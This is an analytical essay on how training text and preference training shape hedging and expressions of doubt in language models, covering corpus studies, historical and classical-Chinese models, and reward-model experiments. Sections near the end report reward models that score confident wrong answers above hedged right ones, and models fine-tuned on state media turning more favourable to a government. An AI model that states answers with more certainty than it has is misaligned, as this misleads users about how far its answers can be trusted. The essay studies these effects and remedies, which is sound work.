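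Cutting hedges doesn't seem to get papers more attention. Shao and Sourati found that by the mid-2010s, less certain papers were more likely to be cited than other papers from the same year, in all ten fields. Papers mentioned on Twitter were also less certain than papers that weren't. These are correlations, and authors may still be cutting hedges to get attention because they are wrong about what readers like. They may also be writing for editors. Yang and Guo think publishers prefer certainty, while Salager-Meyer reported the opposite explanation, that editors distrust a paper without hedges. Neither side offers evidence from editors.

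Boosters are a further problem for this theory. Authors who wanted to sound surer of themselves would presumably use more of them, but Hyland and Jiang found that boosters fell by 38 per cent in applied linguistics, 35 per cent in sociology and 32 per cent in biology, and rose only in electrical engineering. In applied linguistics and sociology, where hedges fell too, authors marked both doubt and certainty less often and made more plain statements. One applied linguist wrote in 1965, "I think these main tenets are indisputable", which contains both a hedge ("I think") and a booster ("indisputable"). Hyland and Jiang guess that articles left less room for such remarks as they came to rely more on data.

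Part of the change is grammatical. "May" and "would" were the most common hedges in applied linguistics and sociology throughout, but their combined rate fell by almost half, while "suggest" and "likely" became more common. "Must", the most common booster in both fields in 1965, had dropped out of the top 20 by 2015. Since modal verbs of doubt and certainty declined together, the most likely reason is that writers are using fewer modal verbs, a trend that Geoffrey Leech and other linguists have documented in written English generally. An author who changes "this may indicate" to "this suggests" is about as tentative as before, but the number of hedges counted falls from two to one if "may", "indicate" and "suggest" are all on the list.

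Grammar can't fully explain the decline, though. Yang and Guo found that adverbs and adjectives such as "probably" and "possible" made up about a third of all hedges in both 1960 and 2020, so they declined roughly as fast as the verbs.

These counts don't show that academics became less afraid of their critics. Peer review is older than the web, and authors may fear reviewers as much as ever but have better data to show them. But if the web frightened academics into hedging, the effect was too small to outweigh whatever reduced their hedging.

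### Dated text from the web

Hedging in online writing may have changed in a different direction, and the only way to find out is to count hedges in old web text. In *Revisiting Expressions of Stance in British English*, Ahmed (2026) compared adverbs such as "perhaps", "maybe" and "definitely" in academic prose and online text from two versions of the British National Corpus, a collection designed to represent British English. One version dates from the early 1990s and the other from the 2010s. In academic prose, the frequency of adverbs that express certainty or doubt stayed almost the same.

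Ahmed reports a higher frequency of all types of these adverbs in online text. The adverbs include "definitely" as well as "maybe", so we can't tell from this whether people online hedge more. The older online sample also has only 213,000 words. A word used 100 times per million words would appear about 21 times in it, but could easily appear 13 or 30 times by chance. The few people who were online in the early 1990s weren't typical of those who came later, so any change in hedging between the two samples could be due to different people writing.

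### Hedging in different kinds of text

The amount of hedging in a model's training text depends on what kinds of text its developers collect and when people wrote it. Comparisons between academic prose, which has a reputation for caution, and other registers depend on what the linguist counts. Hyland and Jiang cite work by Gray and Biber showing that writers comment on their own attitudes and certainty far less in academic prose than in other registers. They also cite work by Biber showing that speech is full of such comments, even at universities. But Ahmed cites a finding by Biber and colleagues that adverbs used for such comments are more common in academic prose than in fiction or news.

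"I'm sure", "unfortunately" and "I think" are common in conversation and rare in journals, while adverbs such as "perhaps" suit formal writing. An academic article can therefore have fewer personal comments than a conversation but more qualifying adverbs than a newspaper.

UMSI (2022), from the University of Michigan's School of Information, describes a large study which found that science news tends to present results with less certainty than the papers do. The blogger Stephen Downes, who quotes this finding, adds that journalists also present single, narrow studies as if they applied widely. A claim such as "Coffee may prevent dementia" is hedged, but it is still an overstatement if the researchers only studied mice.

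A simple count of hedges would be misleading for some registers. In legal text, "may" usually grants a power, as in "the court may order a new trial", so a statute can use the word often without being tentative. Encyclopedia articles might hedge about as often as textbooks, which by Hyland's ratio would have roughly 5 hedges per 1,000 words, about a third of the rate in research articles. This estimate for encyclopedias is inferred from their purpose, not measured.

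Schneier on Security's *AI Learns Language from Skewed Sources* argues that models learn from published writing and scripted speech, which include very little face-to-face conversation, where unsure, half-formed statements are normal. The essay also points out that people are nastier online than in person, and that online quarrels leave a permanent record while spoken apologies don't. If that's right, a web corpus contains too much hostility and too little ordinary doubt.

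### How developers choose the mixture

Developers choose what text goes into a pretraining corpus and how often a model trains on each part. The Pile, a public corpus of about 800 gigabytes, combines 22 smaller collections, including medical papers, physics and mathematics preprints, American court opinions, Wikipedia, and Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Its builders set training to go through the medical papers twice and Wikipedia three times for every pass through ordinary web pages.

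These choices change the amount of hedging, though nobody makes them with hedging in mind. By Hyland's figures, replacing a tenth of a textbook-like corpus with research articles would add about one hedge per 1,000 words. So repeating the medical papers probably raises the rate, and repeating Wikipedia probably lowers it. The date of the text matters too, since a corpus of Science articles from 1997 would have almost twice as many hedges as one from 2021.

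The builders also filtered the ordinary web pages for quality, using a classifier trained to recognise pages similar to those that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. A filter like this removes a lot of spam and advertising, which rarely hedges ("Lose 10 pounds in a week!"), so it should raise the hedge rate. It may also remove rambling personal posts full of "I guess" and "maybe", which should lower the rate. Counting hedges before and after filtering would show which effect is larger.

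Selecting text by upvotes also makes the corpus reflect readers' tastes. If readers reward humble wording, as the commenter on the EA Forum suspected, a filter that imitates their votes will favour it. The model would then be trained on more defensive writing than the web contains on average, even if writers had not become more defensive. If readers prefer bold claims, the filter will have the opposite effect.

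### Questions and answers on Stack Exchange

Forum answers are probably the part of a corpus most relevant to chatbots, which mostly answer questions. In *Navigating the Grey Area*, Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto (2023) counted uses of five hedges, such as "I think" and "it could be", and seven boosters, such as "I know" and "I'm sure", in the Stack Exchange section of the Pile. (This is not the Zhou who studied medical notes.) Hedges were about twice as common in answers as in questions, and boosters were less than half as common.

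This is surprising, since people who answer presumably know more than people who ask. But subtracting the most common phrase from each group shows that the result for boosters depends almost entirely on one phrase.

| Uses per million words | Questions | Answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five hedges | 222 | 436 |
| The same without "I think" | 60 | 134 |
| Seven boosters | 280 | 104 |
| The same without "I know" | 34 | 35 |

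When "I know" is excluded, boosters are equally common in questions and answers. "I know" in a question need not express confidence about the problem. Someone who writes "I know how to open the file, but I can't save it" is explaining which part they need help with. The same can be true of "I'm sure". Zhou and colleagues read a sample of 100 uses of "I'm sure" in questions, and 34 were remarks like "I'm sure it's a simple error", in which the writer admits ignorance or tries to fit in with the experts.

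In a sample of 100 uses of "100%", 44 came with a negation, as in "I'm not 100% sure", and only 3 expressed complete certainty. A program that counted "100% sure" as a booster would therefore often mistake doubt for certainty.

The result for hedges is more robust. It holds without "I think" and without "it should be", which is often a correction rather than a guess. But the difference is smaller when counted per post. There were 64 of these hedges per 1,000 answers and 51 per 1,000 questions, so answers had only about a quarter more. Answers have more hedges per word largely because they are shorter. The published figures imply that the average answer has about 146 words and the average question about 231.

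### What a model would learn from the answers

A base model trained on these sites should use "I think" and "it could be" about twice as often per word when it answers a question as when it writes one. It would learn this difference from the pretraining text, without any post-training.

There are only 64 of these hedges per 1,000 answers, so at least 93 answers in 100 contain none of the five phrases. Those answers may contain other hedges, since any serious list would include many more phrases, but the counts give no reason to think that a model would learn from Stack Exchange to qualify everything. The counts also don't cover disclaimers or refusals. People who don't want to answer a forum question usually don't post, so a forum may contain few refusals for a model to copy.

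Zhou and colleagues also tested how these phrases affect models' answers. They added 50 of them to trivia questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think it's...", and had GPT-3, a base model from 2020, complete the answer. Across four sets of questions, it was right 47 per cent of the time after a hedge and 40 per cent after a booster. On one set, it was right 42 per cent of the time after "I'm certain it's" and 56 per cent after "I would need to double check but maybe it's". With no phrase, the figure was 63 per cent.

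They suggest that the model was imitating its training text, in which people hedge when they answer questions and sound certain when they ask them. On this account, "I'm certain" makes the model continue as if it were someone with a question. The evidence for this explanation is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a different collection from the Pile, so the counts may not describe its training text. The association between boosters and questions comes from the phrase "I know". Most of the drop in accuracy came from phrases with verbs like "realize" and "know", some of which are odd ways to begin an answer. After "We realize it's", GPT-3 named the right capital city only 14 per cent of the time, perhaps because people seldom write that before the name of a city.

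A smaller experiment in the same paper better tests whether a model can learn to hedge when it is less likely to be right. Zhou and colleagues showed GPT-3 about 50 worked examples in which a hedge followed the answer whenever the model had given the correct answer a low probability. On new questions, its hedged answers were right 74 per cent of the time and its unhedged ones 83 per cent, so the hedges gave some information about accuracy, but not much. When they used the same method to teach it to add boosters to its more confident answers, the boosted answers were hardly more accurate than the rest.

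The people who wrote the original answers had several reasons to hedge. In a sample of 100 uses of "I think" in answers, 25 were polite instructions or corrections, such as "I think you meant to write...". Others may have expressed honest doubt, because someone diagnosing a stranger's computer from a two-paragraph description often has to guess. Some may have been meant to avoid downvotes if the answer was wrong. The counts combine all these uses, so they can't be used to measure how often people hedged for each reason.

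Researchers could partly separate the motives by checking whether the answers are correct. Hedged answers should be wrong more often than plain ones if people hedge from honest doubt, but about as often if they hedge out of politeness or fear. The same sites could also be used to test whether the web made people more defensive, since their posts carry dates. Zhou and colleagues pooled posts from different years, so their counts can't show a trend. Researchers would have to count the same phrases year by year, on one site and for similar questions, preferably among people who kept posting throughout, so that a change in who was writing wasn't mistaken for a change in how they wrote. Until they do, the fall in academic hedging is weak evidence about forums, where most people can post without an editor's approval.

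## Models trained on the text of one period, culture or censored source

Models trained on the web have learned from so many kinds of writer that nobody can trace their hedges to any one group. Some researchers have trained models on much narrower collections, such as the literature of imperial China or English books from before the First World War. These models come closest to an experimental test of whether a model gets its caution from its training text. If it does, a model trained on deferential writers should sound more deferential than one trained on blunt writers.

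### A model trained only on classical Chinese

In *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression*, Chen, Lian and colleagues (2026) trained a model on classical Chinese, the literary language that educated Chinese people wrote from antiquity to the early twentieth century. Their corpus of 1.56 billion tokens contains histories, Confucian classics, Buddhist and Daoist scriptures, medical books and about 345,000 poems. The model is tiny by current standards, with 318 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They stopped after pretraining, so no rater or written rule can have influenced how the model hedges.

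They first tested whether the model distinguished real history from invented history. Their measure was *perplexity*, which is high when a text is surprising to a model:

perplexity = e raised to the average of −ln p over all the tokens

Here p is the probability the model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. If the model gave every token a probability of 1/31, the perplexity would be 31. In this model a token is about one Chinese character. There were 92 prompts of each kind.

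| Kind of prompt | Example | Mean perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real event | The general Huo Qubing marches out from Longxi | 31.3 |
| Invented event | Emperor Taizong orders Li Jing to conquer the Arab Empire | 74.7 |
| Real event with an invented detail | The poet Su Shi passes the imperial examination and presents the art of flying | 132.8 |

Invented events were 2.39 times as surprising to the model as real ones (74.7 ÷ 31.3). It can't simply have memorised the real prompts, because none appears in full more than once in the corpus. But fragments of them do appear. The phrase for Huo Qubing's march occurs 40 times and the phrase for conquering the Arab Empire never does, so the model has at least learned which people go with which deeds.

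Perplexity measures how unusual a text is, and unusual text can be true. Chen and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the higher perplexity to mean that the model in some sense knows what it doesn't know. An invented report that a star fell on the Song dynasty's capital and turned into a giant scored 21.7, lower than the 27.1 for a real campaign against the Turks, presumably because Chinese chronicles are full of such omens. A separate set of ordinary classical prompts averaged 229, far above the invented history. The ratio of 2.39 is an average difference between two groups of similar sentences, so it would be a poor guide to whether any single sentence is true.

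### The humility paradox

Chen and colleagues then checked whether the model's output contained expressions of doubt about unfamiliar things. They generated 30 to 50 continuations of each prompt at seven checkpoints and searched them for classical Chinese expressions such as "not know", "have not heard" and "not necessarily". These expressions appeared at an average rate of 8.3 per cent for familiar questions and 3.5 per cent for unfamiliar ones. When they asked what the internet was, the model produced something like a Qing dynasty order about manufacturing. When they asked whether a cat could be emperor, the output was that it could, soon followed by text about filial piety.

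The model therefore expressed more doubt about subjects that its corpus covered than about subjects it didn't, which Chen and colleagues call the *humility paradox*. They attribute it to the manners of the imperial court, where officials in the old texts often begin a reply with a formula such as "this foolish minister does not know", then answer confidently and in detail. The model reproduces the formula when a question resembles those exchanges. The corpus has no such exchanges about the internet, so the model invents an answer without the humble opening.

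If they are right, this is the clearest known case of a model inheriting defensive writing. An emperor could dismiss or execute a minister who wrote to him. The formula made the minister look modest but gave the emperor no information about the subject.

But Chen and colleagues didn't test the explanation. They report one rate for all the expressions, so we can't tell how many matches were courtly formulas. Their list also includes the ordinary words for "not know", so a keyword search would count the opening passage of the *Analects* of Confucius as doubt because it mentions a man who isn't resentful when others do not know him. The familiar questions also followed the question-and-answer format of classical books more closely, so the difference could be one of register.

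The statistical evidence is also weak. Chen and colleagues compared the two rates at each of the seven checkpoints and found a difference with a p-value of 0.023. That calculation treats the checkpoints as independent, but they are snapshots of one training run and closely resemble one another. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and call the effect suggestive. A second run or a new set of questions might not show the effect.

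The corpus is also less ancient than it sounds. Liu (2026), in *Lüshi-1840*, tried to train a similar model on Chinese text from before 1840, drawing partly on the collection that supplied most of Chen and colleagues' corpus. The collection's books carry no dates, so Liu at first dated many by the first dynasty named in their opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty, which ended in 557. The resulting training file contained the modern term for "publishing house" 268 times. Many of the files are modern editions whose editors wrote their notes in the same classical style as the text. If one of those editors noted that a poem's author was unknown, a model could learn that expression of doubt from a twentieth-century scholar.

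### English and Japanese models

Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on two families of older base models. One was GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The other came from the Japanese company rinna. The researchers asked direct factual questions and generated 30 continuations of each. The counts in this table are calculated from their published percentages.

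| Model (parameters) | Doubt on familiar questions | Doubt on unfamiliar questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Classical Chinese (318 million) | 8.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-2 (124 million) | 15 of 300 (5.0%) | 22 of 600 (3.7%) |
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 12 of 300 (4.0%) | 22 of 600 (3.7%) |
| GPT-2 (774 million) | 17 of 300 (5.7%) | 25 of 600 (4.2%) |
| GPT-2 (1.56 billion) | 8 of 300 (2.7%) | 28 of 600 (4.7%) |
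| rinna (110 million) | 0 of 150 | 0 of 150 |
| rinna (336 million) | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 1 of 150 (0.7%) |
| rinna (1.3 billion) | 1 of 150 (0.7%) | 0 of 150 |

Chen and colleagues conclude from these results that the conventions of the training text entirely determine how often a model expresses uncertainty. In one sense this must be true, because a base model has learned from nothing else. The more interesting claim is that a model expresses doubt about as often as its sources did, whatever it has learned about the subject. To show this, they would need to count the same expressions in the training text, which they don't report doing.

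The differences between languages are hard to interpret without it, especially as each language had its own keyword list. Chen and colleagues attribute the lack of doubt in the Japanese models' output to the style of Wikipedia. But rinna also trained the models on CC-100, a large collection of ordinary web pages, where Japanese people presumably do hedge.

The samples are also small. The Japanese models answered only five familiar and five unfamiliar questions. Thirty continuations of the same question tend to be alike, so 150 continuations from five questions are much weaker evidence than 150 independent answers.

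The four GPT-2 models learned from the same text, yet their rates on familiar questions ranged from 2.7 to 5.7 per cent. The difference is nine continuations and may be due to chance, but it hardly supports the word "entirely". The largest GPT-2 was the only one of the eight models to express more doubt about unfamiliar questions than about familiar ones, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. Still, current base models are many times larger, and this test can't rule out that they behave differently.

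The experiment does support the narrower conclusion that none of these base models reliably expressed more doubt where it had less information. There is good reason to expect this, because a model learns to express doubt from writers whose gaps in knowledge differ from its own. When a chronicler writes that nobody knows where a general was born, a model can learn that this particular birthplace is unknown. When the chronicler does know the birthplace, the text states it plainly, and the model learns to state birthplaces plainly, including those it has failed to learn.

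The form of some prompts made doubt even less likely. One was a report that the explorer Zhang Qian had returned from India and presented the art of flying, and the model continued, "The Emperor was greatly pleased." A writer who had just reported this event would be unlikely to question it.

Chen and colleagues argue that models need an explicit training signal, such as RLHF, before they can say "I don't know". This is probably too strong, because Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto partly achieved this with GPT-3 by putting worked examples in the prompt, with no further training. Chen and colleagues also present their results as evidence that refusals come from RLHF. But none of the prompts they describe asked for anything harmful, so the experiment can't show whether a base model would refuse such a request.

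Liu later trained a larger model and three smaller ones with 294 million parameters each. The three smaller models share a design and training schedule, but one was trained on a corpus that ends around 1644, another on a corpus that ends around 1840, and the third on a corpus that adds later court records. To supply the missing count, researchers could tally expressions of doubt in each corpus and in the output of the model trained on it. If training text determines how often a model expresses doubt, models trained on corpora with more such expressions should also produce more of them.

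### English models that stop in 1913 or 1930

People have also trained larger models on old English text, mostly to study the past or to test whether a model can predict events it has never read about. They call these *vintage* or historical models. Their main advantage for studying whether models inherit hedging from defensive web writing is that their training text predates online comment sections.

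The largest of these models is Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe training it on 260 billion tokens of English published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. Some later text got through their filter, and the model learned details of the Second World War and the founding of the United Nations.

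To make a chat version, Levine and colleagues first extracted questions and answers from old books with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias, and fine-tuned the model on them. They then trained it by DPO, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 judging its answers, and finally fine-tuned it on conversations between Talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They admit that this gave Talkie some modern habits. After training, a smaller version spoke in "listicles", the numbered lists common on the web.

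The chat version therefore can't be used to trace where caution comes from, because if it tells someone to consult a physician, it may have learned this from a household manual of 1914 or from Claude. The base version doesn't have this problem.

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, took more care to keep modern language out. Their model, TypewriterLM, has 7.24 billion parameters and was trained on 54 billion tokens of text dated 1700 to 1913, almost 98 per cent of it from books in Harvard's libraries. A few later volumes got in because the catalogue listed some journals under the date of their first issue, so the model can state that Czechoslovakia was founded in 1918.

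For the chat version of TypewriterLM, the researchers required every answer to draw its words from a passage in an old source. A program rejected any answer with a word that was neither in the passage nor on a short list of function words such as "the" and "this". They made 1,000 of these answers and had Claude Opus write a question for each. In a second version, they trained TypewriterLM itself to write the questions and produced about 288,000 question-answer pairs. A modern model helped select the pairs in both versions.

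This method limits what modern models can add, but they can still add some hedges. The list of function words includes auxiliary verbs, so "may" and "might" are presumably always allowed. A model could then turn "this remedy cures a fever" in the source into "this remedy may cure a fever." "Perhaps" and "probably" would have to come from the source. The model that selected the answers could also have chosen hedged ones more often, or less often. Comparing the hedges in the answers with those in their source passages would show either effect.

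Developers of other historical models were less strict. According to Luo and colleagues, the chat version of GPT-1900, a model trained on pre-1900 text, learned from answers that a modern model wrote freely.

### Has anyone measured how much they hedge?

Neither Levine and colleagues nor Luo and colleagues counted hedges, and nobody else appears to have published a count for these models. The closest available test, in *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), is whether Talkie abstains from questions it can't answer. The paper's 866 questions measure how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930, and the right response to 62 of them is "insufficient information". One of those 62 asks for the main advantage of the ferrite rod antenna from the viewpoint of a 1924 radio handbook, about two decades before anyone made such an antenna.

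This tests a useful kind of caution, but the instructions allow the models to answer "insufficient information", so a model can pass by following instructions even if it would never express doubt unprompted. Underwood and colleagues also report the abstention questions only in combination with 172 questions of knowledge and inference.

On this combined set, Underwood and colleagues scored the models by which of several given answers they assigned the highest probability. Talkie's base version chose correctly 44 per cent of the time and its chat version 25 per cent, a difference of about 44 questions out of 234. The chat version may have lost the habit of abstaining, or it may have become worse at recognising facts. Either could explain the whole difference, since 62 of the questions test abstention. When the models wrote their own answers, the two versions scored about the same, 20 and 23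 per cent.

Researchers could make a much better comparison by giving Talkie and its "modern twin" the same unfinished passages and counting hedges in the continuations with one word list. Levine and colleagues gave the twin the same design and amount of computation as Talkie but trained it on FineWeb, a collection of web pages. Both base models are public, and talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, offers the twin for controlled comparisons.

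Unfinished passages would test a base model's hedging better than questions would. A base model often doesn't treat a question as something to answer, so its hedges would be hard to compare with those of people or other models. When Luo and colleagues asked Talkie about historical events from before 1931, the base version gave a fully correct answer 3 per cent of the time and the chat version 35 per cent.

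The passages should come from several registers, such as encyclopedias, textbooks, research articles and letters to newspapers, because books and web pages differ in far more than their age. Half should date from the 1920s and half from the present. If both models hedge more when continuing modern passages, they are responding to the style of the prompt. If the twin hedges more on both old and modern passages, it has learned to hedge more in those registers.

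The experiment would be easy to run. Suppose both models use about 10 hedges per 1,000 words. Then 100,000 words from each model would contain about 1,000 hedges, and the difference between the two counts would vary by chance by about √(1,000 + 1,000) ≈ 45. A real difference of 10 per cent, or 100 hedges, would be more than twice that. Hedges cluster in some passages, so a careful researcher would want several times as much text, but either model could produce it in a few hours.

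The result would need some interpretation, since Talkie might hedge more only because modal verbs such as "may" were more common when its training text was written. Talkie also learned from scanned pages with many misread letters, which its twin did not. A simple list of hedging words would also miss subtler changes. Underwood and colleagues compare an 1888 medical textbook, in which "the real cause of the flow is the ventricular stroke", with a modern model's statement that the heart's contraction is the "primary driver" of blood flow. Neither contains a conventional hedge, but "primary" leaves room for other causes.

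A difference between Talkie and its twin would also be weak evidence of what people in 1930 were like. *What Do Historical Language Models Model?* points out that historical models reflect the texts that survived, which depends on who could write and what libraries kept. A Harvard library, for example, has far more treatises than grocery lists. The web includes many people who would never have published anything in 1930, so if the twin hedged more, it might have learned from less confident writers rather than more frightened ones.

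Models with closer cutoff dates would reduce this problem. In *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained separate models on different periods of English (five, according to Liu). For the web itself, Luo and colleagues mention several families of models with yearly cutoffs from 2000 to 2024, which economists and others built mainly to stop financial forecasts from using hindsight. If online writers grew more defensive over those years, and models inherit the habit, the later models should hedge more when given the same forum answer to continue.

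### Text written under state control

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of fear, because old and new writers differ in many other ways. Government censorship comes closer, since it gives writers an obvious reason to be careful. *Censorship of Online Encyclopedias* (Yang and Roberts, 2021) examines Baidu Baike, which operates under Chinese censorship, and Chinese Wikipedia, which operates outside it and which the government has regularly blocked. The two encyclopedias cover many of the same subjects.

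Yang and Roberts compared *word embeddings* from Baidu Baike and Wikipedia. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word, calculated from the words that appear near it. If "democracy" often appears near "chaotic", their lists will tend to be similar. Yang and Roberts checked whether political terms were closer to favourable or unfavourable adjectives. Terms such as "democracy" were closer to unfavourable words in the Baidu Baike embeddings than in the Wikipedia ones. The difference also appeared when they used the embeddings in a program that judged whether news headlines were positive or negative.

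Censorship is one reason for the difference, but the two encyclopedias also have different contributors. Many people who write for Chinese Wikipedia live in Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere outside mainland China, and might describe democracy differently even without censorship. Embeddings don't produce sentences, so they can't show whether a model trained on Baidu Baike would write "perhaps" more often.

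Hannah Waight and colleagues studied models that generate text. They found text from Chinese state media in large public collections of training data, and found that commercial models had memorised some of its distinctive phrases. When they trained an openly available model further on such text, it answered questions about China's leaders and institutions more favourably. Because they changed the training text themselves, this experiment is better evidence of cause and effect than a comparison of two encyclopedias. They also found that commercial chatbots gave more favourable answers about China's government in Chinese than in English.

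They measured favourability, though, and a model can become more favourable without becoming more cautious. State newspapers seldom sound unsure about the government's achievements, so training on them could easily make a model hedge less. An imperial minister and the editor of a state newspaper both write for a reader with power over them, but the minister professed ignorance, by Chen and colleagues' account, while the editor is more likely to offer confident praise. Whether a model learns to profess ignorance or to praise confidently depends as much on the writers' customs as on their fear.

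Researchers could repeat Waight and colleagues' training experiment and also count the hedges in the models' answers. They would train one copy of a model on state media and another on uncensored Chinese-language news about the same events, then ask both about politics and about harmless subjects such as cooking. If fear made the state-media writers hedge and the model learned to hedge from their text, the first copy should hedge more than the second about politics, but not about cooking.

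## Factual answers before and after training on human preferences

Most of the evidence from factual questions suggests that post-training removes hedges, although many people believe it makes chatbots hedge, whatever habits the base model learned from its corpus. Factual questions are the easiest place to check this belief because researchers can mark each answer right or wrong.

### Asking models how sure they are

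The founding study was *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), by Zhou, Hwang and colleagues. (Kaitlyn Zhou also led the count of hedges on Stack Exchange.) It tested nine chatbots, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, on 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects. Each chatbot answered every question under 49 prompts, for a total of 125,244 queries. One prompt contained only the question, eight also asked the model to explain its reasoning, 24 asked it to state how certain it was, and 16 asked for both. The researchers collected 105 hedges and 76 boosters by reading the models' output, then used a program to search the answers for them.

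When the prompt only asked the question, 5 per cent of answers expressed any certainty or doubt. Asking for reasoning raised this to 16 per cent, and asking about certainty to 65 per cent. Across the 48 longer prompts, 20 per cent of answers had a booster and 14 per cent had a hedge. These chatbots almost never hedged a factual answer unprompted, and when the researchers asked them to show how sure they were, they more often sounded sure than unsure.

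Zhou and colleagues gave the same kinds of prompt to models at different stages of training. They compared OpenAI's davinci (a base model), text-davinci-002 (after supervised fine-tuning) and text-davinci-003 (after RLHF), and compared the Llama 2 base models with their RLHF-trained chat versions. The base and supervised models used more hedges than boosters, and the RLHF models did the reverse. One exception was the smallest Llama 2 chat model, which used more hedges than boosters in the main experiment.

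The comparison only partly isolates the effect of RLHF. The Llama 2 chat models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, so either could have caused the change. OpenAI built text-davinci-002 on a newer base model than davinci and had also trained that base model on computer code. Comparing text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003 comes closest to testing RLHF alone, but OpenAI never published everything it changed between them.

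The result also concerns the balance between hedges and boosters, which can reverse without any fall in hedging. For example, a base model might hedge in 10 per cent of its answers and boost in 5 per cent, while its tuned version hedges in 14 per cent and boosts in 20 per cent. This could easily happen here, because most of the prompts asked for expressions of certainty and base models are bad at following instructions. Comparing how often the base and tuned models hedge unprompted would need a separate count.

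### What reward models learn from raters

Zhou and colleagues then looked for the cause in a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project. They gave it questions like "What is the capital of Palau?", each followed by the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", and recorded its scores. They also showed similar openings to 25 people, who had to choose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

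| Kind of opening | Mean reward score | How often people relied on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain statement | 4.03 | 86% |
| Booster | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedge | −1.86 | 10% |

A model trained to maximise these scores should stop hedging. It should also stop using boosters, which scored 3.2 points below plain statements. Because the reward model scored plain answers highest, its scores are a poor explanation for why RLHF models tend to use boosters. They fit better with the finding that 95 per cent of answers had no marker when the prompt contained only the question.

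In the raters' judgements used to train the reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02 per cent of rejected texts and 4.47 per cent of chosen ones. Boosters were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95 against 2.72 per cent). Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favour of boosters.

The penalty for hedging was much larger than the preference data imply. Plain openings scored 5.9 points above hedged ones, which implies odds of about 360 to 1 (e raised to 5.9) in favor of the plain opening. But if hedges occur independently in the two texts of a pair, raters chose the text without a hedge only about 53 times in 100 when the other text had one. Those odds, 1.13 to 1, correspond to a score difference of 0.12, and the measured penalty is nearly 50 times that.

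One likely reason is that the test replies were fragments. The reward model had learned from whole texts, and a reply that ends at "I'm not sure, maybe it's" looks like a failed one. Raters may also dislike hedges more in short factual answers than in the summaries and conversations that made up much of the data, so the average would not show this difference.

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) later tested the same reward model on complete answers, comparing "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X" on four sets of questions. The model's accuracy at scoring a right answer above a wrong one fell by 9.4 percentage points when the hedge was added to the right answer. When both answers were wrong and only one had a hedge, the model scored the plain one higher between 61 and 73 per cent of the time, depending on the question set. A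 steady score gap of 5.9 points would have put the plain answer ahead nearly every time. The bias against hedging is therefore real, but the use of fragments in the earlier test probably accounts for much of its apparent size.

Fein and colleagues also tested four newer reward models, which penalised hedges more. Their accuracy fell by 22.6 to 30.6 points, and the average drop across all five models was 22.6 points. On MMLU questions, one of the newer models, which led a public ranking of reward models at the time, scored a hedged wrong answer above a plain wrong one only 2.4 per cent of the time, and a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 46 per cent.

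Some penalty for hedging is reasonable, because a plain right answer is more useful than a hedged one, and Fein and colleagues also rank it higher. The fault is in scoring a plain wrong answer above a hedged right one. The phrase they used is also a strong hedge, and a single "probably" might have lowered the score less.

The penalty for hedging varies between questions. On one of four sets of questions, a reward model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the plain version of a right answer above the hedged version 85 per cent of the time when it could pick out the right answer, but only 24 per cent of the time when it couldn't. That is close to what a developer would want. But on the other three sets, the same model penalised hedges whether or not it could pick out the right answer.

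Developers could remove most of this bias. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's activations for hedged and plain versions of the same answers, then subtracted that component from the activations whenever the model scored a text. The five penalties shrank to between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1 per cent, so the models' accuracy didn't depend on penalising hedges.

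Even the raters' slight dislike of hedges could matter, because preference training amplifies it. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used in the earlier aspirin example, odds of 1.13 to 1 become 1.13 to the tenth power, or about 3.4 to 1. A model that hedged in 20 per cent of its answers before training would hedge in about 7 per cent afterwards. Theory predicts this drop for the optimal model, but no one has observed it. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Fein and colleagues trained a chatbot on the reward models they tested and counted its hedges.

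Raters may also fail to penalize the mistakes that a hedge would have excused. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) used a regression to estimate how much different kinds of error lowered raters' overall scores, and factual errors had a relatively low weight. If wrong answers lower a model's score only slightly and hedging lowers it too, the model scores better by answering plainly, whether or not it is right. Other graders have the opposite effect. The AI grader in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, is instructed to give credit for doubt that matches an answer's errors.

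### Losing hedges and losing calibration

A model can be well calibrated without ever hedging. Suppose it is asked the same question 100 times and answers "Paris" 70 times and "Lyon" 30 times. By one common measure, its confidence in Paris is 70 per cent, even if no answer includes the word "probably". Researchers can also measure confidence from the probabilities the model assigns to tokens. Post-training could harm calibration by these measures without affecting the model's hedging, or the reverse.

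In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled models' answers to each question repeatedly and grouped them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as the same. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. When about 70 per cent of a model's samples gave the same answer, that answer was right about 70 per cent of the time.

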